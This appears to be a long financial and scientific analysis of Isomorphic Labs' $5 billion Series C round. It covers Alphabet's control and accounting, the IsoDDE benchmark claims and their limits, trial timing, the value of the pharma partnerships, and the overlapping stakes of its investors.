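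When a parent consolidates a company that outsiders partly own, it reports their share as a noncontrolling interest. If Isomorphic lost $1 billion in a year and outsiders owned 20% of it, Alphabet would include the full loss in its operating results, then assign $200 million of it to the outside holders further down the income statement. Alphabet's noncontrolling interests rose from $3.4 billion to $7.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the increase probably came from Waymo, since outsiders paid $3.76 billion into Alphabet's subsidiaries in those six months, $3.2 billion of it in the quarter of Waymo's funding round.

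Alphabet discloses very little about Isomorphic itself in its filings. Its annual report for 2025 described the company alongside Waymo in a passage on the Other Bets, which suggests that Alphabet consolidates both. It doesn't name Isomorphic in the financial statements for the second quarter of 2026 or the notes to them. The Other Bets lost $3.9 billion on revenue of $793 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of $2.5 billion a year earlier. Isomorphic's costs may explain some of the increase, but Alphabet doesn't break the figure down. Alphabet's third quarter ended seven weeks before Isomorphic announced the Series C, too early to include that money.

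As long as Alphabet keeps control, it books no profit when Isomorphic sells shares to outsiders, however high the price. The money goes straight into shareholders' equity. Alphabet also counts Isomorphic's unspent money in its reported cash, including what came from Greenoaks or Sequoia.

If Alphabet lost control of Isomorphic, it would immediately remove Isomorphic's assets and debts from its accounts, record its remaining shares at their current value, and report the difference as a gain or loss. Suppose Isomorphic was worth $50 billion and had net assets of $6 billion, of which the accounts assigned $2 billion to outside shareholders. If Alphabet's stake fell to 49% and it lost control, it would replace net assets of $4 billion with shares worth $24.5 billion. The pre-tax gain of $20.5 billion, none of it in cash, would be more than 75% of the net income Alphabet reported for the third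 quarter.

After losing control of Isomorphic, Alphabet would probably use the equity method, which applies when an investor has significant influence but not control. It would report its share of Isomorphic's profit or loss on one line, and Isomorphic's research costs would no longer reduce Alphabet's operating income. Giving up control of a large loss-making subsidiary can therefore make the parent's accounts look better. This gives Alphabet a mild incentive to give up control eventually, although only its reported results would improve.

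GFiber, Alphabet's broadband business, is about to go through this change. In March 2026 Alphabet agreed to move it into a new company in return for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion promissory note and 49.99% of the shares. When the deal closes, Alphabet expects to stop consolidating GFiber and use the equity method instead.

### Hassabis, DeepMind and Google's computers

Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when Pratty reported on the Series B in May 2026. In August he became Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, according to 董. He still has a senior job at Isomorphic's largest shareholder, but he no longer runs the laboratory that Isomorphic came from.

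The change could help the outside investors by leaving Hassabis more time for Isomorphic. But someone else now handles DeepMind's daily priorities, so he may find it harder to assign its researchers to a problem that matters to Isomorphic. His new post probably gives him influence over research across Alphabet, which may make up for this.

Hassabis is both Alphabet's chief scientist and Isomorphic's chief executive, and the two companies' interests will sometimes conflict. Suppose DeepMind builds a much better model of how cells respond to drugs. Alphabet might earn most by selling access to every pharmaceutical company through Google Cloud, while Thrive and Sequoia would want Isomorphic to have exclusive access. Hassabis would then be advising the seller while negotiating for the buyer. Investors often deal with such conflicts by requiring independent directors to approve contracts with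 the majority shareholder. Isomorphic has not disclosed whether it has such a rule.

AlphaFold is the most obvious example of the technology the two companies share. Anyone can use AlphaFold2 commercially, so Isomorphic would keep access to it whoever owned the company. Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3 jointly with Google DeepMind and can use it in its business. DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code in November 2024 for non-commercial use only, so a rival drug company can't simply download it and design medicines with it.

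Nobody has published the agreement that gives Isomorphic this right, so it is unclear whether the licence would survive a loss of control by Alphabet. If it lasts only while Isomorphic belongs to the group, Alphabet would have a great deal of power over any sale. The agreement may also cover future models, which could matter more than AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic has been building its own models since AlphaFold 3, and the less IsoDDE depends on DeepMind's work, the less these terms matter.

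Isomorphic probably also depends on Alphabet for computing. Hassabis mentioned "very secure compute pipelines" to Bloomberg at a time when, according to Dina, turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia was worrying some AI companies. Isomorphic hasn't named its supplier. Google is the obvious candidate because it designs its own AI chips, which would also explain why Hassabis wasn't worried about Nvidia.

According to its accounts, Alphabet manages technical infrastructure centrally and charges the cost to its businesses, generally based on their usage, headcount or revenue. If Isomorphic gets its computing this way, it pays close to cost and doesn't have to compete with outside customers for scarce chips. An independent Isomorphic would probably have to contract with Google Cloud or another provider and pay the provider's profit margin too. For a company that trains large models, this could be one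 of the most expensive consequences of leaving Alphabet.

Isomorphic now depends much less on Alphabet for cash. Endole's figures show that the London company's net assets rose by £110 million in 2024, although it issued £182 million of new shares, so it used up roughly £70 million (about $90 million). Even at ten times that rate, $5 billion would last more than five years. A subsidiary with several years of cash can make its own plans more easily than one that has to ask its parent for money every year. Alphabet could still replace the board if it has a majority of the votes, but it can no longer stop a project just by declining to fund it.

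### Waymo and the path of continued control

Waymo is the best precedent for a subsidiary that takes a lot of outside money but stays under Alphabet's control. It first sold shares to outsiders in 2020. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a post-money valuation of $126 billion. The investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital led the round.

Alphabet remained Waymo's majority owner after one of the largest funding rounds ever, and reportedly planned to supply all but about $3 billion of the money. At the round's valuation, $3 billion bought 2.4% of the company, so Alphabet's stake can't have fallen by more than 2.4 percentage points.

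Three outside firms led that round, but Alphabet supplied about four fifths of the money. So although Greenoaks and Sequoia led Isomorphic's Series C, they may not have supplied most of the $5 billion.

Six of the ten investors that Isomorphic named in November also took part in Waymo's round:

- Alphabet
- GV and CapitalG
- Sequoia Capital, which co-led both rounds
- Andreessen Horowitz
- Temasek

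Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Temasek had already accepted a minority position under Alphabet at Waymo before they bought shares in Isomorphic's Series C. They presumably expected a similar position at Isomorphic, and may have used the Waymo terms as a starting point. MGX has an indirect link to Waymo, because Mubadala, one of its founding partners, invested in Waymo through its own investment arm.

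### Verily and the loss of a majority

By contrast, Alphabet lost majority control of Verily, its health technology company, in a round that raised $300 million of outside money, according to Developments Today's *Alphabet Lets Go of Verily*. The article, which is based on a report by the biotech news site Endpoints, attributes the change to dilution but doesn't give Alphabet's stake before or after the round.

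Dilution alone would have taken Alphabet below half of Verily only if the valuation was low or Alphabet's stake was already close to half. If Alphabet owned 60% and bought nothing, the new investors had to buy more than a sixth of the company to push it below 50%. For a $300 million investment, that means a valuation under $1.8 billion. If Alphabet owned 80%, the valuation had to be under $800 million, the amount Temasek alone paid for a minority stake in 2017. The deal may also have changed the rights attached to Alphabet's shares, which can end its voting majority without any new investment.

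Alphabet could easily have afforded to keep control of Verily. The whole round cost about as much as Alphabet spends on data centres and other equipment in half a day, and buying part of it might have been enough. The small sum supports the suggestion in Developments Today that Alphabet was allowing or even encouraging Verily to become independent. According to the article, independence should help Verily recruit people who want shares in a stand-alone company and give it more options for a later sale or stock market listing.

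| | Waymo | Verily | Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | $16 billion | $300 million | $5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $126 billion | Undisclosed | Reportedly about $50 billion |
| Alphabet's contribution | Reportedly about $13 billion | Undisclosed | "Significant", amount undisclosed |
| Alphabet owns a majority | Yes | No | Very probably |
| Main business | Driverless taxi rides | Health data and research services | Drug design, with no drug on the market |

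Isomorphic looks much more like Waymo. Its reported valuation is rising, it has attracted many of the same investors, and Alphabet has put money into every round. Alphabet probably supplied almost three quarters of the Series B, not far below its reported share of Waymo's round. Its contribution to the Series C is the main uncertainty. If outsiders paid for most of that round, Alphabet's stake in Isomorphic is falling faster than its stake in Waymo.

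The resemblance to Waymo could also fade. Verily once attracted large outside investments too, and Alphabet gave up its majority only after Verily had changed direction several times. Waymo already sells rides in several cities, so Alphabet regularly sees results from its investment. Isomorphic won't have comparable results until its drugs have gone through trials. A series of failures could make Alphabet less willing to keep buying shares, and if it skipped a few large rounds, it would soon lose control of the company.

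### What a stock market listing would change

Isomorphic has not announced a plan to list its shares. It has no urgent need to after raising $5 billion, but its venture investors will eventually want a way to sell their stakes.

Alphabet could keep control of Isomorphic after a listing. Both main American exchanges let a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors, operate without a majority of independent directors, although it must tell investors it is using the exemption. Alphabet could also protect its position by holding shares with extra votes, as its own founders do.

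A listing would change the outside investors' rights more. Preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares when a company lists, so their holders lose most of their vetoes and the right to be repaid first. In return, they can sell their shares, normally after about six months.

A listing would also make most of the missing information public. For a US listing, Isomorphic would have to publish a prospectus showing the stakes held by its directors and by anyone with more than 5%, the votes attached to each class of shares, and its important contracts with Alphabet. Those contracts would probably include the terms on which it uses DeepMind's models and Google's computers.

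## What Isomorphic had shown before the round

By November 2026 Isomorphic had published good evidence that its models can predict how molecules bind to proteins. It had published almost nothing about its drugs, and no patient had taken one. The investors probably saw confidential data, but outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), and on what its executives and partners have said.

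### What IsoDDE predicts

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket, a hollow in the surface of a protein. A chemist designing such a drug needs to know where the protein has pockets, how a given molecule would fit in them, and how tightly it would bind. In a summary of the report, Isomorphic Labs (2026) presents IsoDDE as a single system that predicts all of this, and how an antibody attaches to its target.

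Predicting a molecule's position is hard partly because proteins can change shape to accommodate it. Some pockets, known as cryptic pockets, stay hidden until a molecule binds there. In one of Isomorphic's examples, IsoDDE correctly placed a molecule in a cryptic pocket of NKG2D, a receptor on immune cells. AlphaFold 3 failed on the same case.

A molecule can fit a pocket and still bind too weakly to work as a drug. As MoveTheNeedle.news explained, an estimate of binding strength helps chemists decide which molecules are worth the cost of laboratory testing. The established method, free energy perturbation, simulates the forces between atoms while one candidate molecule gradually turns into another. It is accurate but slow, and unlike IsoDDE, it needs a protein structure already measured in a laboratory.

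Isomorphic's best example of finding a pocket is cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for destruction. For 15 years researchers believed that drugs could act on it mainly through one pocket, where thalidomide binds. Dippon and colleagues then found a second, cryptic pocket by experiment and published it in 2026. IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's sequence alone. The Isomorphic scientist Stecuła stressed in an interview, *How a Google DeepMind spin off hunts hidden drug targets*, that nobody had disclosed the second pocket before. If so, the model can't simply have reproduced it from its training data. But Isomorphic chose the example, and a full test would also measure how often IsoDDE predicts pockets that don't exist.

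### The benchmark results

Isomorphic compared IsoDDE mainly with AlphaFold 3, physics-based simulation, and Boltz-2, an open-source model from researchers at MIT. The company's summary gives several results only as ratios. Buntz, the biotech news site Endpoints News, and Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* give some of the underlying numbers.

| Prediction | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison | Source |
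|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a small molecule | Runs N' Poses, hardest group | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23% | Endpoints News |
| Antibody on its target | FoldBench | About 76% correct | AlphaFold 3: 48% | Buntz |
| Antibody on its target, strict standard | 334 unfamiliar cases | No percentage given | 2.3 times AlphaFold 3's rate, 19.8 times Boltz-2's | Isomorphic Labs |
| Binding strength | Public laboratory measurements | Correlation of 0.85 | FEP+, a physics-based program: 0.78 | Dubach |

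The 50% success rate is probably the most important number for investors. Runs N' Poses sorts its cases by how closely they resemble AlphaFold 3's training data, and the 50% comes from the least similar group. A model can do well on familiar proteins by reproducing known answers, but the case for a general engine depends on its results on unfamiliar ones. IsoDDE got half of the hardest cases wrong, so chemists can't rely on any single prediction. But they can make and test several molecules, and doubling the success rate saves a lot of that work.

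IsoDDE's 19.8-fold advantage over Boltz-2 on antibodies could mostly reflect how rarely Boltz-2 succeeded. If IsoDDE met the strict standard in 40% of cases, for example, AlphaFold 3 would have met it in 17% and Boltz-2 in 2%. On FoldBench, IsoDDE's advantage over AlphaFold 3 is a factor of 1.6.

For binding strength, speed may matter more than the gain in accuracy. In the simplified bell-curve example used to test Greenoaks' argument about optimisation, the best-scoring of 1,000 molecules would have a true quality 2.5 standard deviations above average if scores had a 0.78 correlation with true quality, and 2.8 if the correlation were 0.85. If the faster method could score a million molecules and stayed equally accurate on all of them, its best pick would be 4.1 above average. Maintaining that accuracy would be difficult, because a larger search reaches more unusual molecules.

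### What outsiders could not check

Several independent scientists were impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who builds open versions of AlphaFold, told Nature that IsoDDE was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but complained that "we know nothing of the details". James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had "seemed far beyond other groups".

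The 27-page report doesn't explain how Isomorphic achieved the results. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, attributed them to a "combination of everything", including major changes to the model's design. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE on new cases without the company's permission, so the published scores are Isomorphic's own measurements.

Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug design, was most concerned about data leakage, which happens when a model's training data includes test cases or close relatives of them. Suppose 50 of 100 test molecules were in the training data, and the model predicts all of those correctly but only 40% of the others. It would score 70%, even though its accuracy on new molecules is 40%. Walters told Endpoints News that leakage is very easy to cause when training models of this kind, and that Isomorphic had not described how it separated its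 training and test data.

One of Isomorphic's binding tests came from CASP16, a 2024 contest in which entrants made predictions without knowing the answers. Isomorphic reported its result in 2026, so the contest's blind format does not by itself rule out leakage of the answers into its model.

Ramy Farid, who runs Schrödinger, criticised the comparison with physics-based methods. He thought the report gave too little detail about how Isomorphic had obtained those results and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". Schrödinger sells physics-based software, so Farid has a commercial reason to object. But a simulation's accuracy depends heavily on how carefully someone sets it up, so readers need to know how that was done to judge the comparison.

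Scientists also disagreed about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo, who works on protein structures at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structural data, and that nobody outside knew how much this had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was making large gains without it (Scientific American). The answer matters to investors because rivals will struggle to match a lead that came from exclusive data as long as the data stays exclusive, but may catch up within a year or two if the lead came from better methods and public data.

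At least one rival believes it was already level with Isomorphic. In a press release, Deep Origin (2026) congratulated Isomorphic on matching results that Deep Origin had presented on the Runs N' Poses benchmark at a conference in August 2025. The claim comes from a competitor, and matching results on one test would not mean matching the whole system. Still, it is a reason not to treat the comparison with AlphaFold 3, which was almost two years old by then, as a measure of Isomorphic's lead over the field.

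A prospective investor could settle much of this without learning the secret method. It could hire a laboratory to measure a few dozen unpublished structures, ask Isomorphic to predict them, and compare the results. It would need to test the current system, because Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, told Nature that the company has versions of IsoDDE besides the one in the report, some of which use other data. Nobody has reported whether Greenoaks or Sequoia asked for such a test.

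### The drug programmes

Isomorphic had 17 active programmes in May 2026, in cancer, immune disease and cardiovascular disease, according to Buntz. By November it had more than 20, according to Hassabis (Dina). A programme is an effort to develop a drug for a particular purpose, and it may not yet have a molecule worth testing in people. Isomorphic has not published how many of its programmes have such a molecule, or whether the two totals count partnered programmes the same way.

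In its November release, Isomorphic Labs mentioned "positive preclinical results" in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in work with partners. It gave no data and does not appear to have published detailed results elsewhere. "Positive" could mean that a molecule blocked its target in a dish, or that it shrank tumours in mice at a safe dose, which would be much stronger evidence. The number of failures also matters, because a company with 20 programmes can nearly always find some good results to mention.

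Even a successful set of 20 programmes would not obviously justify the reported valuation of about $50 billion, or $2.5 billion per programme. If all 20 reached human trials and won approval at the industry's average rate of 12%, the company would have two or three drugs. The investors must therefore expect IsoDDE to raise the success rate, produce many more programmes, or both.

### The moving date of the first trial

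Hassabis originally gave the end of 2025 as the date for the first trials. He later told Endpoints News that he had misspoken and had meant that Isomorphic would choose its first preclinical candidate by then. The company was preparing for trials that year. It appointed a chief medical officer, Ben Wolf, in June, and in July Fortune's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (2025) reported that it was getting ready to test its drugs in people.

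In January 2026, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he expected the first trials by the end of the year. Jaderberg said in February that the company was "pushing really hard toward the clinic" and denied any delay. But on 2 November he told a Bloomberg conference in London that the drug work was still preclinical and that Isomorphic was in its "first innings", Dina reported.

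Two weeks later, when the Series C closed, Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target. He said the company's regulatory submissions were on track and that it would have more to announce in 2027. His comments suggest that a trial will start in 2027, although he did not say so. In the United States, a company can normally begin a trial 30 days after applying, unless the regulator objects, so a first dose there by 31 December would require an application by about the start of December. The January target could slip even if the submissions are on schedule.

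A delay of some months matters mainly as evidence about speed, which is a large part of what Isomorphic is selling. It has little effect on the value of a drug that might sell for a decade or more. Hassabis said in 2024 that he hoped to cut the discovery stage before preclinical testing from an average of five years to two, according to Sifted. Isomorphic's age doesn't show whether he has succeeded, because the company spent its early years building models. Outsiders can't check either, because Isomorphic doesn't publish when each programme began or when it produced a candidate.

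### What the partnerships are worth as evidence

In May, Isomorphic Labs called its partnerships with Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson "a significant validation" of its approach. The known upfront payments total $82.5 million and are the main amount the partners owe even if every project fails.

Milestone payments are worth much less than their total because the largest usually depend on the least likely events. The table shows an invented example of four payments totaling $300 million for one drug. Half of all projects are assumed to produce a candidate that enters trials.

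| Event | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate enters trials | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| The drug enters phase 2 | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
| A regulator approves it | $70 million | 6% | $4.2 million |
| Sales pass a high threshold | $200 million | 2% | $4 million |

The expected total is about $19 million, or 6% of the headline amount. Discounting for time would lower it further, since the last payment might be 15 years away. A partner can also usually end a project early for reasons unrelated to the molecule's quality.

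The partner can therefore announce a large headline figure at little cost. The figure also makes both sides look good, because the designer appears to have won a billion-dollar contract and the drug company appears to have secured an important technology. Even the upfront payments are small for the companies that made them. Lilly spent about $11 billion on research and development in 2024, so its $45 million payment equaled about a day and a half of that spending.

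Novartis's decision to expand its deal in 2025, after seeing about a year of Isomorphic's work, is better evidence. The financial terms stayed the same, so Novartis was not obviously willing to pay more than before, but it is unlikely to have added work if the first projects had gone badly.

Outsiders can learn less from the Merck deal because the two companies had no earlier partnership. Robinson (2026) reports in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that Merck contributes its own data, which Isomorphic will combine with IsoDDE. This arrangement could be valuable to Isomorphic if the contract lets it apply what it learns to other projects.

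A milestone payment would be stronger evidence than any of these signatures, but neither of Isomorphic's 2026 funding releases mentions one.

### Jaderberg's case that the method works

In a September 2026 article marking five years of the company, Jaderberg wrote that "our hypothesis has been proven" and that preclinical data was helping the company prepare for clinical development (Dina). In the May release, he had said that the "drug design engine works" and had found viable candidates "with unprecedented speed".

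*哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), a detailed and very enthusiastic article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, uses an unnamed protein, Target D, as its main example. A drug designer first specifies which protein to target, what effect to have on it, how selective the molecule should be, and how well it should dissolve and pass through cell membranes. An AI agent then searches for two to four days, trying many different chemical structures before concentrating on the most promising ones.

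These requirements often conflict. A change that makes a molecule dissolve better may stop it from entering cells. The agent therefore looks for molecules on the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse. According to 新智元, conventional screening tests libraries of 100,000 to a billion existing compounds, and such a library covered only a small part of the area the agent explored.

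Isomorphic then made some of the designs and tested them in the laboratory. It compared them with reference molecules from the scientific literature that had taken human experts three to five years to develop. The AI designs reportedly performed very well. The company also said it had designed molecules that open previously unknown pockets and confirmed in the laboratory that they work as intended.

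If this account is accurate, the result is impressive and much closer to real drug design than a benchmark is. It addresses the worry that high scores on a computer won't hold up in a laboratory. But Isomorphic hasn't named the target, so no one else can make the molecules and repeat the tests. The result is also a single example that the company selected. 新智元 describes the designs as excellent starting points for further development, so the few days of searching replaced only part of the usual work.

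Jaderberg's claim is reasonable if the hypothesis is that general AI models can design molecules that behave as intended in the laboratory, but premature if it is that those molecules make better medicines. His remark in November about the "first innings" suggests that he sees this difference.

He also told an audience at WIRED Health that Isomorphic's molecules are so potent that people could take lower doses, with fewer side effects, according to *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. This is plausible for side effects that occur when a drug binds to the wrong protein. But if healthy tissue needs the protein that the drug is meant to block, a molecule that binds only to that protein would still cause harm.

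### Why better binding may not mean better medicines

Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) describes a long-running split between advocates who expect AI to transform drug research and cynics, many of them experienced drug developers. One sceptic, Dubach, accepts that IsoDDE predicts binding very well but doubts that this solves the harder problem of whether a drug helps patients. No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug when the Series C closed.

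A molecule that binds perfectly to the wrong target still fails, usually in phase 2, the first serious trial of whether a drug works. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and phase 3 confirms the benefit in many more patients. If 60% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 60% of the remainder pass phase 3 and win approval, the overall success rate is the 12% average. Better molecules that raised the phase 1 rate to 90% would lift the total to 18%. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would lift it to 24%.

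Early results for AI drugs are roughly what sceptics would expect. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that they tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2, close to the usual rate. Ten is too few to settle whether the advantage lasts, and most of those molecules came from older and weaker models than IsoDDE. Bilodeau also points to Verge Genomics, whose AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to progress beyond an early trial.

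Stecuła's interview contains a good reply to the sceptics. Researchers know of many proteins with strong links to disease that they have no way to design a drug against. If IsoDDE finds usable pockets on those proteins, Isomorphic can choose targets with better evidence instead of ones that are merely easy to drug. Better binding prediction could then raise the phase 2 success rate indirectly. That depends on which targets Isomorphic has chosen, and it has not named any in its own programmes.

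Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, also notes that investors are shifting towards clinical-stage companies. One of Isomorphic's rivals, Insilico Medicine, already has results from patients. It used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, against that target. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial of rentosertib with 71 patients in China. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on a placebo.

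The trial was small, short and designed mainly to test safety, and the uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlapped. A larger trial could easily show a smaller benefit or none. But Insilico had a named drug, a named target and published measurements from patients, and Isomorphic had none of these for its own programmes when it raised $5 billion.

Insilico took about three years to get from the first human dose to those results. At that pace, a first Isomorphic trial in 2027 would produce comparable data in about 2030. Evidence of whether a cancer drug works could come sooner, because first trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers, and scans can show within months whether tumours are shrinking.

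## What the choice of investors does and does not show

The list of investors is modest evidence that Isomorphic's technology works. An investment is most informative when the investor has seen private data, could lose a sum that matters to it, understands the business and has no other ties to the seller. None of the ten named investors clearly meets all four conditions. For example, GV has the most experience with drug companies, but it invests Alphabet's money. Greenoaks looks independent of Alphabet but has little experience with drug companies.

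### Four tests of an investment

Private data matters a lot here because Isomorphic has published so little about its drugs. The co-leads probably saw more of it than the other new investors. But many investors wanted shares before there was much to see. Six months before the company published IsoDDE's results, Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, said in Sifted's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs boss* (2025) that investors called him every week.

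The size of an investment matters relative to the investor's total funds. An investment of $1 billion would be minor for Temasek but would exceed the UK Sovereign AI Fund's whole budget. Venture firms invest mostly other people's money and typically keep about 20% of the profits. A firm that invested $1 billion would earn about $400 million if the stake tripled, but its clients would bear nearly all of the loss if the stake became worthless. A small chance of a huge success is therefore more attractive to the firm than to someone investing their own savings.

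Ties to the seller can also influence an investor's decision. Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Temasek all own shares in Alphabet's Waymo and may hope to join Alphabet's future deals. This could make them less concerned about the price of this deal, though there is no evidence that it did.

| Investor | Access to private data | Money at risk | Experience with drugs | Other ties to Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
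| Greenoaks | Probably good, as co-lead | Probably large | Little | None known |
| Sequoia Capital | Probably good, as co-lead | Probably large | Some, through AI drug companies | Waymo |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Probably less than the co-leads | Unknown | A dedicated team | Waymo |
| Thrive Capital | Shareholder since March 2025 | Unknown for this round | Some, through AI drug companies | None known |
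| MGX | Shareholder since May 2026 | Probably small for its size | Little | Indirect, through Mubadala |
| Temasek | Shareholder since May 2026 | Probably small for its size | Considerable | Waymo and Verily |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | Shareholder since May 2026 | Probably a few million pounds | Little | None known |
| GV | Shareholder since March 2025 | Alphabet's money | Extensive | Alphabet is its only client |
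| CapitalG | Shareholder since May 2026 | Alphabet's money | Little | Alphabet is its only client |

Alphabet, the tenth investor, knows Isomorphic best, but as the majority owner it is closer to the seller than to an outside buyer.

### The missing biotech specialists

Isomorphic has not named a specialist biotech fund or a drug company as an investor in any of its three rounds. The "several other new investors" in the Series C could include either. But an investment from a respected biotech fund would have addressed an obvious doubt about the company, so Isomorphic had good reason to name any such fund that took part.

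Comparable companies have attracted specialist investors. ARCH Venture Partners, a biotech investor, backed both Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, and Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company that launched with $1 billion. According to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Chai Discovery in its $400 million round in July 2026, Dimension was one of the lead investors and Yosemite took part. Dimension invests where technology meets the life sciences, and Yosemite focuses on cancer.

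Price may explain the difference better than doubts about the science. ARCH joined Altos and Xaira at the start, when an investor can still get a large stake. Suppose a $1.5 billion specialist fund can put at most 10% of its money into one company. That $150 million would buy 0.3% of Isomorphic at a $50 billion valuation. To make five times its money, the fund would need Isomorphic to reach at least $250 billion, far more than Pfizer was worth at the start of 2026. The same $150 million could have funded a quarter of Kailera Therapeutics' $600 million round, the largest in American biotech in 2025. According to S&P Global, Kailera has already finished phase 2 trials of an obesity pill in China.

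Drug companies have another reason to stay out. Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and Merck compete with one another, and Novartis might hesitate to share data with a designer that Lilly partly owned. Their absence from the list of shareholders is weak evidence of what they think of IsoDDE. Chai hasn't named a drug company among its investors either. (One of them is called BDT & MSD, but those last three letters stand for Michael S. Dell, not for Merck.)

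PitchBook's Ben Zercher thought the division between technology and biotech investors was probably healthy. He told BioSpace in May that technology investors could use rounds like Isomorphic's to put money into biotech, leaving other companies and their backers to concentrate on bringing medicines to patients.

Isomorphic may also need technology investors. Murdoch told Sifted that the company was "clearly not classic biotech or tech" and valued Thrive's experience of growing companies in new categories. Fortune (2026) reported that the Series B would pay for more computing power and data as well as drug programmes. Investors who have financed large AI models are used to paying for computing years before any revenue arrives and have some idea of when a bigger model is worth the cost, advantages that a biotech fund may lack.

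Both arguments weaken as Isomorphic approaches trials, because it wants to get drugs to patients itself. In *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic's $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare's future* (Garfinkle, 2025), Vince Hankes, a partner at Thrive, explained the firm's investment by comparing Isomorphic's approach to computer-aided design in aviation. He said nobody today would want to fly in a plane that engineers had designed by hand. The comparison suits the design of molecules, but engineers understand airflow much better than biologists understand most diseases, and even a well-designed aircraft needs test flights. Hankes also looks after Thrive's investment in OpenAI, so the firm's expertise is probably stronger in AI than in medicine.

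Isomorphic's choice of diseases makes this less of a problem. Garfinkle reports that the company planned to start where the chemistry is difficult but scientists already understand how the disease works. Hassabis ruled out Alzheimer's as a first target because too much about it is unknown. When the disease is well understood, a lot depends on whether the models can design the molecule, and a technology investor with good scientific advisers could assess that. Judging a trial plan or a safety problem takes other skills. GV probably has them, since Sifted cites a count of 133 biotech companies in its portfolio, but GV isn't an outside investor.

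### Investors with stakes in competitors

Thrive backed Chai before it backed Isomorphic. MedPath names Thrive, OpenAI and Dimension as the leads of Chai's $30 million seed round in 2024, and Thrive has taken part in all three rounds since. Sequoia invested in Chai in July 2026, four months before it co-led Isomorphic's Series C. Fenwick counts Sequoia among four lead investors in Chai's July round, while pharmaphorum's *AI specialist Chai Discovery raises $400m* describes Index Ventures as the lead and Sequoia as a supporter. Kulkarni lists two more AI drug companies, Xaira and Iambic Therapeutics, among Sequoia's investments.

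Thrive, MGX, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz all own shares in OpenAI, which owns shares in Chai and, as Dina noted, has competed directly with Isomorphic since releasing a life-sciences model in 2026. Alphabet also has a stake in a competitor. It is a large shareholder in Anthropic, which paid about $400 million for a small drug-design start-up, according to The Next Web's *Chai Discovery raises $400M at $3.8bn* (2026). At least five of the ten named investors therefore have money in another company working on AI for drug discovery. The conflict is milder for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Chai, because drug design is a small part of what those two companies do.

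These holdings could make an investor better informed. If Thrive has seen confidential results from both Chai and Isomorphic, it can compare them, which most outsiders can't do, and its decision to keep buying Isomorphic shares means more. But companies often withhold technical details from shareholders who also back a rival, and an investment firm may bar the partners responsible for each company from sharing information. Isomorphic is unusually secretive about IsoDDE's methods, so it has a strong reason to want such precautions. None of the companies has said what arrangements it made.

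When an investor owns several competitors, its purchase of shares in one is also weaker evidence that it expects that company to succeed. Suppose that one AI drug company will eventually be worth $500 billion and the others nothing. Ignoring dilution and the long wait, an investor that buys Isomorphic shares at a $50 billion valuation breaks even on average if the company has a 10% chance of being the winner. At Chai's valuation of $3.8 billion, the chance needed is less than 1%. An investor could sensibly buy both while expecting each of them to fail. To triple its money on average, it would need to give Isomorphic a 30% chance, which still makes failure more likely than success.

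Drug companies are also working with more than one AI developer. Lilly and Novartis, Isomorphic's first two partners, both work with Chai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models* reported that partners at Index, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia all gave drug companies' use of Chai's models as a reason for investing. By that standard, Isomorphic's partnerships count in its favour but don't set it apart from Chai.

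Greenoaks' investment seems the most likely to reflect a choice of Isomorphic in particular, because the firm makes few investments and isn't among the named investors in Chai's latest round.

### How the round compares with others

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic, Series C | November 2026 | $5 billion | Preclinical |
| Altos Labs | January 2022 | $3 billion | Preclinical |
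| Isomorphic, Series B | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Preclinical |
| Chai Discovery, Series C | July 2026 | $400 million | Drug companies already using its models |

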